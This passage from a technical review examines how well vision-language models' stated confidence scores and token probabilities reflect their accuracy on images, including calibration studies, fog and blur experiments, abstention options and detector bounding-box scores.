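Most of these models were badly overconfident, and the table allows a rough estimate of their average confidence. A model's average confidence differs from its accuracy by at most its ECE, and by exactly its ECE if the model is overconfident in every bin. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. Even without that assumption, o3's average confidence was lower on MathVision, the harder test, since it was at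 least 69.0% on MMMU-Pro and at most 67.1% on MathVision.

Differences in accuracy don't explain o3's advantage. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only about three points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was a fifth as large.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, their evidence comes from two models made by one company, which has not published how it trained them. The two models also differed a lot. On MathVista, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388, much closer to the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.418 than to o3's 0.242. Some other feature of o3's training could explain its better calibration.

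*VMMU* (2025), a later test on Vietnamese questions about images, found the same contrast between o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 96.8% and an ECE of 0.482, while o3 had 56.7% and 0.177. Claude Sonnet 4 fell between them, with 76.1% and 0.285.

Calibration was usually worse when a problem came as a picture. Xuan and colleagues compared the two formats using IsoBench, a set of problems that each exist in equivalent picture and text forms, such as a function shown as a plotted curve or written as a formula. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 on the pictures and 0.131 on the text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 0.431 and 0.200. However, o3 was better calibrated on the pictures, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.081 on the text.

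The main results include no AUROC, so they don't show whether o3's lower scores fell on its wrong answers.

### Tests of newer models

The benchmark closest to an object report is *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It tests whether a model can name what a picture shows, from common things to very rare ones. The researchers also asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at 47.4%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 36.8% and GPT-5.2 at 28%.

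Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of 95 or higher on more than 85% of the questions, but it answered 47.4% of them correctly overall. Even if all its correct answers were in the high-confidence group, at most 56% of that group would be correct (47.4 / 85).

Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the best ECE of any model, at 0.379. It also gives a slope, which measures how much accuracy rises with stated confidence and would ideally be 1. Kimi K2.5's slope was 0.550, so ten more points of confidence went with about five and a half more points of accuracy. Moonshot built both the benchmark and Kimi K2.5, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's miscalibration. The questions are much harder than naming a refrigerator, so the gap between confidence and accuracy should be smaller for objects in an ordinary kitchen.

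For text, some 2026 models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked four-option questions and told the models what the confidence scale meant, including that 25 stood for a pure guess. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smoothed ECE of 0.059. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but its smoothed ECE was 0.115. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accuracy hardly rose with stated confidence.

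*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models with published results, along with models from four other labs, as agents that answer questions from evidence. On the version of the test with buried evidence, the models gave a confidence of 80 or more to 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 to only 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Fable 5 spread its scores out more. The scoring gave no credit for declining to answer, and no model declined.

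Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on images for models released in the second half of 2026. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) is the closest in date and reports September results for four models on MMMU-Pro. Stated confidence was competitive with other ways of estimating confidence only for the strongest of the four. Better models may therefore be better at scoring their own answers about images, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

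### Turning token probabilities into a score

One can also read the probability that the model computed while writing the answer, instead of asking it for a number. Software usually returns this probability as a natural logarithm, so a value of −0.105 means $e^{-0.105}$, or 0.90.

The simplest case is an answer of one token, such as the letter of an option. *Instinct vs. Reflection* takes the probability of each option's letter at the position where the answer goes, and divides it by the total for all the options:

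$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(j)}$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.12, C 0.05 and D 0.03, and puts the remaining 0.20 on other first tokens, such as "The". The four letters total 0.80, so A's normalized probability is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

Yes/no questions work the same way, and the token probability can still be overconfident. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B 13,077 yes/no questions about dialogues between two people who each have a map, and limited each answer to one token. When the model could see both maps, its average token probability was 0.91. The ECE was 0.094 on questions where the right answer was "yes" and 0.403 where it was "no". The model leaned toward "yes", and its token probability was hardly lower when that answer was wrong. In an object report, the risk of overconfidence would be highest for objects that are not in the image.

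An object's name often takes several tokens. Invented probabilities for "refrigerator" could be 0.50 for "ref", 0.98 for "riger" and 0.99 for "ator". There are at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Formula | "refrigerator" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean | $\bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\bigr)^{1/T}$ | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ | 0.82 |

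The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole name. It tends to shrink as names get longer, so researchers often normalize it for length by taking the geometric mean (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense). *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, 2026) uses the mean negative log-probability over all the tokens of a reply. This is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean, so more confident replies have lower values. Here it would be 0.24.

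Averaging has its own flaw, which is that it favors long object names. Once the model has written "ref", the rest of the word is nearly certain, and those easy tokens raise the average. A one-token name such as "cup" that also starts at 0.50 would stay at 0.50 by every method, so a program that ranks objects by average token probability would place it below the longer name.

The first token's probability can also be low because the model is undecided between two words for the same object. Suppose "ref" gets 0.50, "fridge" gets 0.47, and all other tokens together get 0.03. The model is almost certain that the kitchen has a refrigerator, but the first token's probability is only 0.50. Adding up the probabilities of the synonyms would fix this, provided the software returns the alternatives and somebody has decided which words count as synonyms, which is harder for "mug" and "cup" than for "fridge"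 and "refrigerator".

In a list, an object's name also shares probability with the names of other objects the model could mention next. Stated confidence may have an advantage here because the number can refer to the object rather than the word.

The other difficulty is access to token probabilities, since most users see only the text of a reply. *Instinct vs. Reflection* calls them "readily accessible via standard APIs", but the only commercial models it reports them for are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it analyzes stated confidence. Ferdous quotes an earlier study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus that used stated confidence because the researchers had no access to token probabilities. Developers have to check the documentation for the exact model, since support for one model doesn't guarantee support for its successor.

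### Seven models, scored both ways

*Instinct vs. Reflection* has the broadest comparison of the two scores on images. The researchers gave five open models and two commercial ones multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They asked each model to state a probability for every option, took the option with the highest token probability as its answer, and compared that token probability with the score the model had stated for the same option. These are the results on MMBench, a general test of understanding images:

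| Model | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.134 | 0.081 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.051 | 0.110 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.092 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.044 | 0.376 |

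Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all seven models. It was also better calibrated for the five open models, but not for the two from OpenAI. GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, so it is the better choice for users who need calibrated numbers, but its token probability was much better for finding mistakes.

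Token probability also had the higher AUROC for all seven models on MMStar, which has harder questions, and ConBench, which tests consistency. For GPT-4o, token probability scored 0.74 and stated confidence 0.59 on MMStar, and 0.91 and 0.78 on ConBench. GPT-4o's stated confidence again had the lower ECE on both benchmarks.

Token probability lost its advantage for several open models on MMMU-Pro, the college-level test. For InternVL2.5-4B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.32, meaning that right answers tended to have lower token probabilities than wrong ones, while stated confidence reached 0.78. Stated confidence also had the higher AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.72 against 0.57), InternVL3.5-8B (0.70 against 0.50) and MiniCPM-V-2.6 (0.58 against 0.44). The researchers conclude that neither score is reliable at every level of difficulty, so they combine the two.

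Token probability did worst for GPT-4o on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, and an ECE of 0.549. For the five open models, token probability had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 on the same questions, so the diagrams probably didn't cause GPT-4o's poor result.

The likelier explanation is an error in reading the probabilities. The share of answers counted as right can be calculated from the paper's figures for the area under the precision-recall curve and its chance-corrected version. For GPT-4o on AI2D, that share is about 21%, no better than guessing among four options, but elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy on AI2D as 68%. Software that matched the probabilities to the wrong option letters could produce this discrepancy. If so, the result shows how easily a token readout can go wrong unnoticed, and it is not evidence about GPT-4o's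 judgment.

Other figures in the paper conflict. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench gives an accuracy of 88%, but the paper reports 59%. The researchers also recorded a confidence of 50 whenever a reply had no readable score, which could distort the results for a model that often ignored the format. The large, repeated gaps in AUROC would probably remain if these problems were fixed, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE, such as GPT-4o's 0.060 against 0.076, is weak evidence on its own.

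The researchers also sorted GPT-4o's answers by stated confidence to see how many errors would remain if a user accepted only the most confident ones. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the error rate stayed below 10% even with every answer included. On MMMU-Pro, accepting only the most confident answers would have raised the error rate from about 67% to about 81%.

Rewording the request didn't reliably help in tests of six prompts on open models, including one that asked the model to play a cautious expert and one that asked for a range instead of a single number. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to reason step by step lowered its expected calibration error on MMBench from 0.168 to 0.070, but the same instruction made MiniCPM-V-2.6's calibration worse.

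### A hundred photographs of food

Ferdous compared the two scores on much smaller models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which are about the same size and can run on a consumer graphics card. The multiple-choice test used 100 photographs of dishes from the Food101 collection. Ferdous damaged them in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution) at three strengths each. With the clean originals, that made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models. The token score was the arithmetic mean over the answer's tokens.

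Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed in its narrow band just below 0.90 even when accuracy fell to 0.22 in very low light. The model got only one clean photograph wrong, so conditions with more mistakes are better evidence about which score finds errors. These are the results for conditions with at least seven:

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
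| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium glare | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability was clearly better in every row but the last. In very low light, where the model was nearly always guessing, neither score was much use.

Ferdous gives 95% confidence intervals for each AUROC and highlights four conditions where the intervals for stated confidence and token probability don't overlap. But in each of these, the model got only one answer wrong. The intervals come from randomly redrawing the 100 answers 2,000 times, and with one mistake in the data, the redraws can only repeat that mistake. The resulting interval looks narrow but doesn't show how the AUROC would change with a different mistake. There is stronger evidence of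 a difference for motion blur, medium low light and loss of resolution, where the model made seven or eight mistakes and the intervals also don't overlap. For strong glare, they overlap slightly (0.55 to 0.83 for stated confidence, 0.80 to 0.98 for token probability).

When Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs each, only one of SmolVLM's fifteen replies contained a readable confidence score. The others gave only the name of a dish, such as "Pho." SmolVLM's token probability had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96 and was less informative than Qwen2-VL-2B's. The highest values came from conditions with few mistakes. With strong glare, which caused 26 mistakes, the AUROC was 0.67.

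The nearly constant 0.90 may come partly from the prompt. Of three templates, only one got readable scores from Qwen2-VL-2B. That template included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, and the model may have stayed near that number. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt could have had an effect but did not test alternatives at scale. The study also does not show whether larger models have the same gap between stated confidence and token probability.

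Ferdous also tried to repair the stated confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction that stretches or compresses scores by one fixed amount. For a single probability $p$ and a constant $T$, it works like this:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. Ferdous chose $T$ using separate clean photographs, where the model was slightly underconfident because it was right almost every time. The best value was $T = 0.5$, which squares the odds, so a score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.988 (odds of 81 to 1).

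Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs. In strong low light, it raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756 because it made the model even more confident while it was wrong 78% of the time. The ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or lower. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it couldn't have improved the AUROC in any condition. It also can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the score is nearly the same for every photograph.

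These results probably overstate how well token probability works as a score for object reports. The food questions and the benchmark questions supplied the possible answers, so the model never had to choose between "fridge" and "refrigerator" or decide which object to mention next. Lai and colleagues, and Chen, Yang and colleagues, found that token probability had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.67 for objects in free image captions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable AUROC for the scores that a model writes beside the names in a list.

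## Whether the scores fall when the image becomes hard to see

A model that writes 0.90 beside every answer will look well calibrated on clear photographs if it gets about 90% of them right. Damaging the photographs shows whether the score depends on them. Suppose an experimenter adds fog to a street scene until nobody could tell a bus from a truck, but keeps the question, answer options and request for a score the same. Accuracy will fall to 25%, the level of guessing with four options. A score that depends on what the model can see should fall to about 0.25 too, while a habitual 0.90 will stay the same. Du ran a version of this test by adding noise to the part of each picture that contained the answer. Accuracy dropped sharply, but a confidence score computed from token probabilities barely changed.

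The score should fall only as far as accuracy does. A refrigerator that fills a third of the frame is still obvious under moderate blur, so a score of 0.98 is still right. A test therefore has to degrade the images enough to cause mistakes, and measure both accuracy and confidence at every step. Ferdous did this for two small models and found that their stated confidence barely changed as the photographs got worse.

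### Fog measured in meters

Fauzan and Surya ran a much larger test in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, from October 2026. They took 1,000 COCO photographs of scenes with a vehicle or another outdoor object, drew a red box around one object in each, and asked what was in the box. The model chose from four options, three of which were objects not in the picture. Common objects appeared as wrong options about as often as they were the right answer. Always picking the most common object would have scored only 29%.

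They added the fog with a standard formula for how air scatters light. For each pixel,

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

$J$ is the original color, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $t$ is the share of the original light that gets through, $z$ is the distance to that point in the scene, and $V$ is the visibility. The constant 3.912 makes $V$ the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. For something 13.8 m away, a typical distance in these photographs, 81% of the light gets through at a visibility of 250 m, 42% at 62.5 m and 3% at 15.6 m. Fauzan and Surya repeatedly halved the visibility, from 250 m to 1.95 m. They drew the red box after adding the fog so it stayed visible.

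They tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. SmolVLM2-2.2B never wrote a readable score. For the other four, each cell gives accuracy followed by average stated confidence:

| Model | Clear photograph | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.74, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.90 | 0.31, 0.92 | 0.24, 0.93 |
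| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.99 | 0.36, 0.99 | 0.29, 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.41, 0.72 | 0.31, 0.61 |

At 1.95 m all four models were guessing, but their average stated confidence was between 0.61 and 1.00. InternVL's score rose slightly as the object disappeared. Only Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell much, and at the end it was still twice the model's accuracy.

Token probabilities also fell too little, ending between 0.68 and 0.84 for these four models. They still ranked answers well in moderate fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, their AUROC was 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. The lower figure is expected, because no score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, but the average token probability was still 0.81 when it should have been near 0.25. Token probability is usually the better score, but for Qwen3-VL-4B it dropped only to 0.84, while stated confidence dropped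 to 0.61.

Fauzan and Surya used two controls to check that a model couldn't answer without seeing the object. One replaced the photograph with a plain gray image and kept the red box. The other put the question and the box on a different, clear photograph. Accuracy was 24% to 30% with the gray image and 25% to 29% with the wrong photograph, so a model could learn almost nothing about the answer from the options and the box alone. An earlier trial with 200 photographs failed this check. Accuracy on the gray image was 11% to 16%, well below chance, because the wrong options didn't yet match how common the objects were.

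Models can probably answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered visual questions with no image attached, and it did better than when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. It apparently used cues in the questions. On questions like these, accuracy can stay well above chance after the image becomes useless, which makes a confident model look better than it is.

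The gray image is also the clearest example of models giving confidence scores without visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-2B was on average 90% confident about which object was in a box on a blank gray rectangle, and Gemma was 99% confident.

To measure how far confidence lags behind accuracy, Fauzan and Surya define a "blind-spot width":

$$W = \log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}$$

$V_{\text{acc}}$ is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clear photographs to chance, and $V_{\text{aware}}$ is the same point for confidence. If the two fall together, $W$ is zero. If confidence doesn't reach its halfway point until the fog is ten times thicker, $W$ is 1. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy started at 0.99, so its halfway point was 0.62, which it reached at 12.4 m. The halfway point for its stated confidence was 0.60, but confidence never fell below 0.90, even at the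 last step, 1.95 m. $W$ is therefore at least $\log_{10}(12.4/1.95) = 0.80$. For all four models, the fog could get at least 6.2 times thicker after accuracy reached its halfway point without confidence reaching its own.

$W$ stays the same if all the distances are wrong by the same factor, because both visibilities change by that factor. This helps because the distances came from a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. But $W$ only shows whether confidence crosses the halfway line. Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell to 0.61, just above its line of 0.60, so it gets the same result as Gemma, whose score didn't change at all.

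Measuring visibility in meters also shows why other tests can miss the problem. Most studies of damaged pictures use five standard severity levels from a collection called ImageNet-C. On Fauzan and Surya's scale, its fog levels correspond to visibilities of about 110 m down to 55 m. At all five levels, the models' accuracy was within five points of its value on clear photographs, so high confidence was mostly justified. Accuracy collapsed between roughly 30 m and 4 m, in thicker fog than any of the standard levels.

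The tests used small models, small images (at most 448 pixels on a side), and simulated fog, and nobody measured how well people do on the same images. Gemma was tested on only 600 photographs from the collection, and Qwen3-VL-4B on only 400. None of these limitations seems likely to explain a confidence of 0.90 on a gray rectangle.

It is less clear how the result applies to an object report, because the red box forced the model to name something it couldn't see. A model asked for the top five objects in a foggy street could leave out the distant bus and list the nearby bench, and its high scores would then be correct. The risk of overconfident scores is greater when the user asks for more objects than the picture clearly shows.

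### Asking for a low number, and offering a way out

An obvious remedy is to tell the model what to do when it can't see. Fauzan and Surya tried three wordings on 300 of the photographs. The first asked how confident the model was that its answer was correct, and the second asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The third told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. These are the average scores at a visibility of 1.95 m:

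| Model | Accuracy | "How confident" | "How likely" | "Give a low number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Qwen gave its highest score when the prompt explicitly told it to score low. With the "how likely" wording, Qwen's score fell from 0.99 on clear photographs to 0.73 on hard-to-see ones. That is the right direction, but 0.73 is still more than three times Qwen's accuracy. The same wording raised InternVL's score.

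Giving the models a way to decline worked much better. In a separate run, they had a fifth option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The table shows how often they chose it on clear photographs and at 7.8 m, where accuracy without the option was between 28% and 41%.

| Model | "Too unclear", clear | "Too unclear", 7.8 m | "I don't know", clear | "I don't know", 7.8 m |
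|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1% | 85% | 0% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2% | 97% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 92% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3% | 95% | 1% | 88% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 96% | 100% | 48% | 99% |

The first four models' use of the option that named the reason closely tracked their accuracy, and they tended to start choosing it slightly before accuracy had fallen halfway. With "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B lagged behind. On the plain gray image, it declined only 45% of the time and otherwise picked an object. SmolVLM2 declined too often, calling 96% of the clear photographs too unclear, although it could identify 85% of the objects in them.

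So the models had information that the picture was useless, and it affected which option they chose but hardly affected the confidence they stated. Abstention also depends heavily on the kind of question. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, say, a bus, with "yes", "no" and "too unclear" as options, the same four models chose "too unclear" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 m. In the thickest fog they answered "no" to almost everything, and three of them gave an average confidence of 0.99 or 1.00. The exception was InternVL, whose stated confidence on these yes/no questions fell from 0.94 to 0.40, although it had never dropped below 0.90 when the model had to name the object.

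*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about whether an object is present. Most models rarely chose "unknown" even when the picture contained no usable evidence. If a murky photograph might show a kettle, it is therefore probably better to ask what the object is, with "the image is too unclear to tell" as one of the answers, than to ask "Is there a kettle?"

### Commercial models

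In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 hard ones about Japanese scenes, and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly and average confidence hardly changed. Average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model at every severity. In one example, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep and answered, with 95% confidence, that there was a tag on its ear. After the researchers added moderate noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. Confidence did fall in some cases. For a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's confidence fell as the blur increased,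 and its answer shifted to Lake Como.

On the hard questions, calibration error rose steadily as the damage became more severe, for all three models and all three kinds of damage. With only 29 questions, the upward trend is more reliable than the size of any one gap.

GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error, probably in part because it refused to answer more often, especially on blurred pictures. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and confidence, so the worst pictures dropped out of GPT-4V's results. Leaving them out is reasonable, because declining is the right response to a picture nobody could read. On the counting tasks, the models almost never refused. They had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number, and most of the time fewer than a quarter of their ranges did.

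These models are now several generations old. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested much newer ones in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash. They studied the damage done when the service shrinks large pictures before the model receives them, which most users never notice. A photograph of 4000 × 3000 pixels reaches these Claude models at 2212 × 1659. An object list for an ordinary phone photograph may therefore be based on a degraded picture.

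Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, and added the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell." They sent each photograph whole, and then again with up to nine tiles cut from the original at full resolution. If a model answered correctly with the tiles but not with the whole photograph, the detail was in the file and the model had most likely lost it the first time. This is what the models had answered in those cases, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

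| Model | "Not enough detail" | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four declined about half the time. When they answered, Claude usually gave low confidence and Gemini never did. Claude's confidence was useful for deciding when to send the tiles. Sending them only after Claude declined or gave a confidence below 70 was within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always sending them, and used 62% to 70% as many image tokens. With Gemini, the same rule was 2.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than always sending the tiles.

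Some of these cases are luck, since a few answers also went from right to wrong when the tiles were added. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and answered each question once. The same comparison isn't possible for OpenAI's models because the service rejected most of these photographs as too large.

Age and size alone don't determine whether scores respond to the picture. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that newer and larger models handled ambiguous images better than earlier ones, but the Claude and Gemini models here are of similar age and behaved very differently. Training is the most likely cause, though neither company has published enough to show what in the training made the difference.

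A second experiment in the same study shows how a high score can mislead even when the model is right. Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on gray backgrounds, some far too small to be legible after the images were shrunk. They asked the models for the code, whether it was readable, and a confidence score. On the unreadable codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted as confident 98% of the time. In every one of those answers, the model had reported that it couldn't read the code, and the high score referred to that judgment. A program that kept only the score would have mistaken these answers for confident readings of the code.

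Other tests of recent models also find that confidence falls too little, but they measure confidence differently. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on medical images with damage that radiologists had graded so that a diagnosis was still possible. Overconfidence grew with the damage. The study measured confidence by how consistently a model answered when asked repeatedly, so a model that made the same mistake every time counted as fully confident. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models labeled their own confidence low, medium or high. The share of wrong answers labeled "high" rose from 17% to 32% when the researchers corrupted the text, video and audio together, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the video from that of the text and audio.

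When asked about a type of image damage in general, models usually predict that it will lower their accuracy. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed models three example questions at a given level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions they would get right. Nearly every open model predicted a drop under blur (24 of 25) and when part of the picture was covered (23 of 25). Most predicted too large a drop, often to zero correct answers, even though guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their actual drops much more closely than the open models did. Models seem to have more trouble applying this general expectation to the score for a particular answer. When Kim and Moon asked for a confidence score right after each answer, the scores were a poor guide to where a model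 was weaker than its rivals, and the token probabilities of the same answers were a better one.

### A score as a witness's report

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, argues that researchers have been judging these numbers by the wrong standard. It says that calibration suits signals that behave like measurements, such as a classifier's softmax output. It argues that when a vision-language model writes "I'm 95% sure", the sentence is testimony, a witness's report of what was visible, and that treating it as a measurement is a category error.

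The paper proposes three norms for such a witness. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, the philosophers' term for anything that undermines the grounds for a belief. For example, a witness who learns that the window was fogged up should become less sure about the face they saw through it. The second is that confidence should be linked to reasons, so that weak reasons come with low confidence. The third is cross-modal coherence, which means roughly that the words and the picture should fit together.

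The paper illustrates the norms with a small probe of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The researchers added noise, covered part of the image, challenged the answer in text, or pressed the model without giving a new reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the image was mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited got weaker.

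Testimony can be checked for calibration just as measurements can. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is making a statement to an audience, and anyone can still count how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The paper accepts that calibration over many answers detects the model's overconfidence. Its stronger point is that calibration can miss a failure to respond to evidence. Suppose a model scores every answer 0.80, and gets 95 of 100 right on clear photographs and 65 of 100 on foggy ones. It is right on 160 of 200 overall, so its ECE is zero, though the fog had no effect on its scores. This is more a reason to compute ECE separately for clear and foggy photographs than to adopt a different standard. Computed that way, ECE is 0.15 in each group. The fog study in effect did this at each visibility.

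Unlike calibration, the norm about reasons can be applied to a single reply. If a model writes that only the handle of an object is visible behind the toaster and then scores "kettle" at 0.98, a reader can see that the two don't match without knowing what the object is. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a related complaint about text models, which can have well-calibrated internal probabilities and still mislead people by stating everything flatly. Printing a score with each object avoids that fault only if the score reflects the model's doubt.

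The probe is weak evidence about how Claude behaves in general. If a model gets 27 of 30 items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%, so a stated confidence of 0.95 could be far too high or exactly right. A model can also reasonably stay confident about a bus in mild haze, because the four confident models in the fog study still identified at least 94% of the objects at a visibility of 62.5 m. The later Claude models that Vohra and Xu tested did lower their scores when a detail was lost, though on a different task and with an explicit option to decline.

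Asking for reasons is also a limited safeguard, because the reason printed next to a score may have had little to do with producing it. Yang and colleagues found that hiding a model's reasoning from it barely changed its stated confidence. Although a mismatch between the reason and the score is good grounds for doubting the entry, agreement is much weaker grounds for trusting it.

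## Scores attached to bounding boxes

Many vision-language models can also give the location of each object as a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it. An entry in the kitchen report then looks like this:

```json
{"bbox_2d": [412, 230, 468, 305], "label": "cup", "score": 0.92}
```

The first two numbers are the top-left corner of the box in pixels, and the last two are the bottom-right corner. The box makes the claim more specific. If the model draws it around a jar on the shelf, the entry is wrong even if there is a cup by the sink. Anyone can check this by drawing the box on the photograph. But the model still wrote the 0.92 as text, and here too it may have done so only out of habit.

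### How a detector computes its score

A purpose-built detector computes a score for each candidate box in the course of finding it. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes the score as the detector's certainty that an object of the named category is at that location. In detectors that accept any phrase as a query, the score comes mainly from a comparison of two vectors, $v$ for the image region and $t$ for the phrase:

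$$s = \cos(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

A learned layer then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

This formula may explain why small objects get low scores. Soon and Hsieh explain that $v$ is an average over the pixels in the region. A distant cup covers few pixels, so random noise doesn't average out, and $v$ points slightly away from where it should. This lowers the expected similarity to "a cup", even when the box is placed exactly right.

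Scores from different detectors aren't on a common scale. On a synthetic agricultural dataset, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the best cutoff was 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO World and 0.10 for OWLv2. The same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

### Boxes written as text

A vision-language model writes a box coordinate such as "412" the same way it writes a word such as "cup", so its reply contains a confidence score only if the request asks for one.

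For developers who can see token probabilities, the average over a box's coordinates is a poor guide to whether the box is right. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,200 descriptions, each of one object to find in a COCO photograph. The average coordinate probability separated right boxes from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.612 to 0.665.

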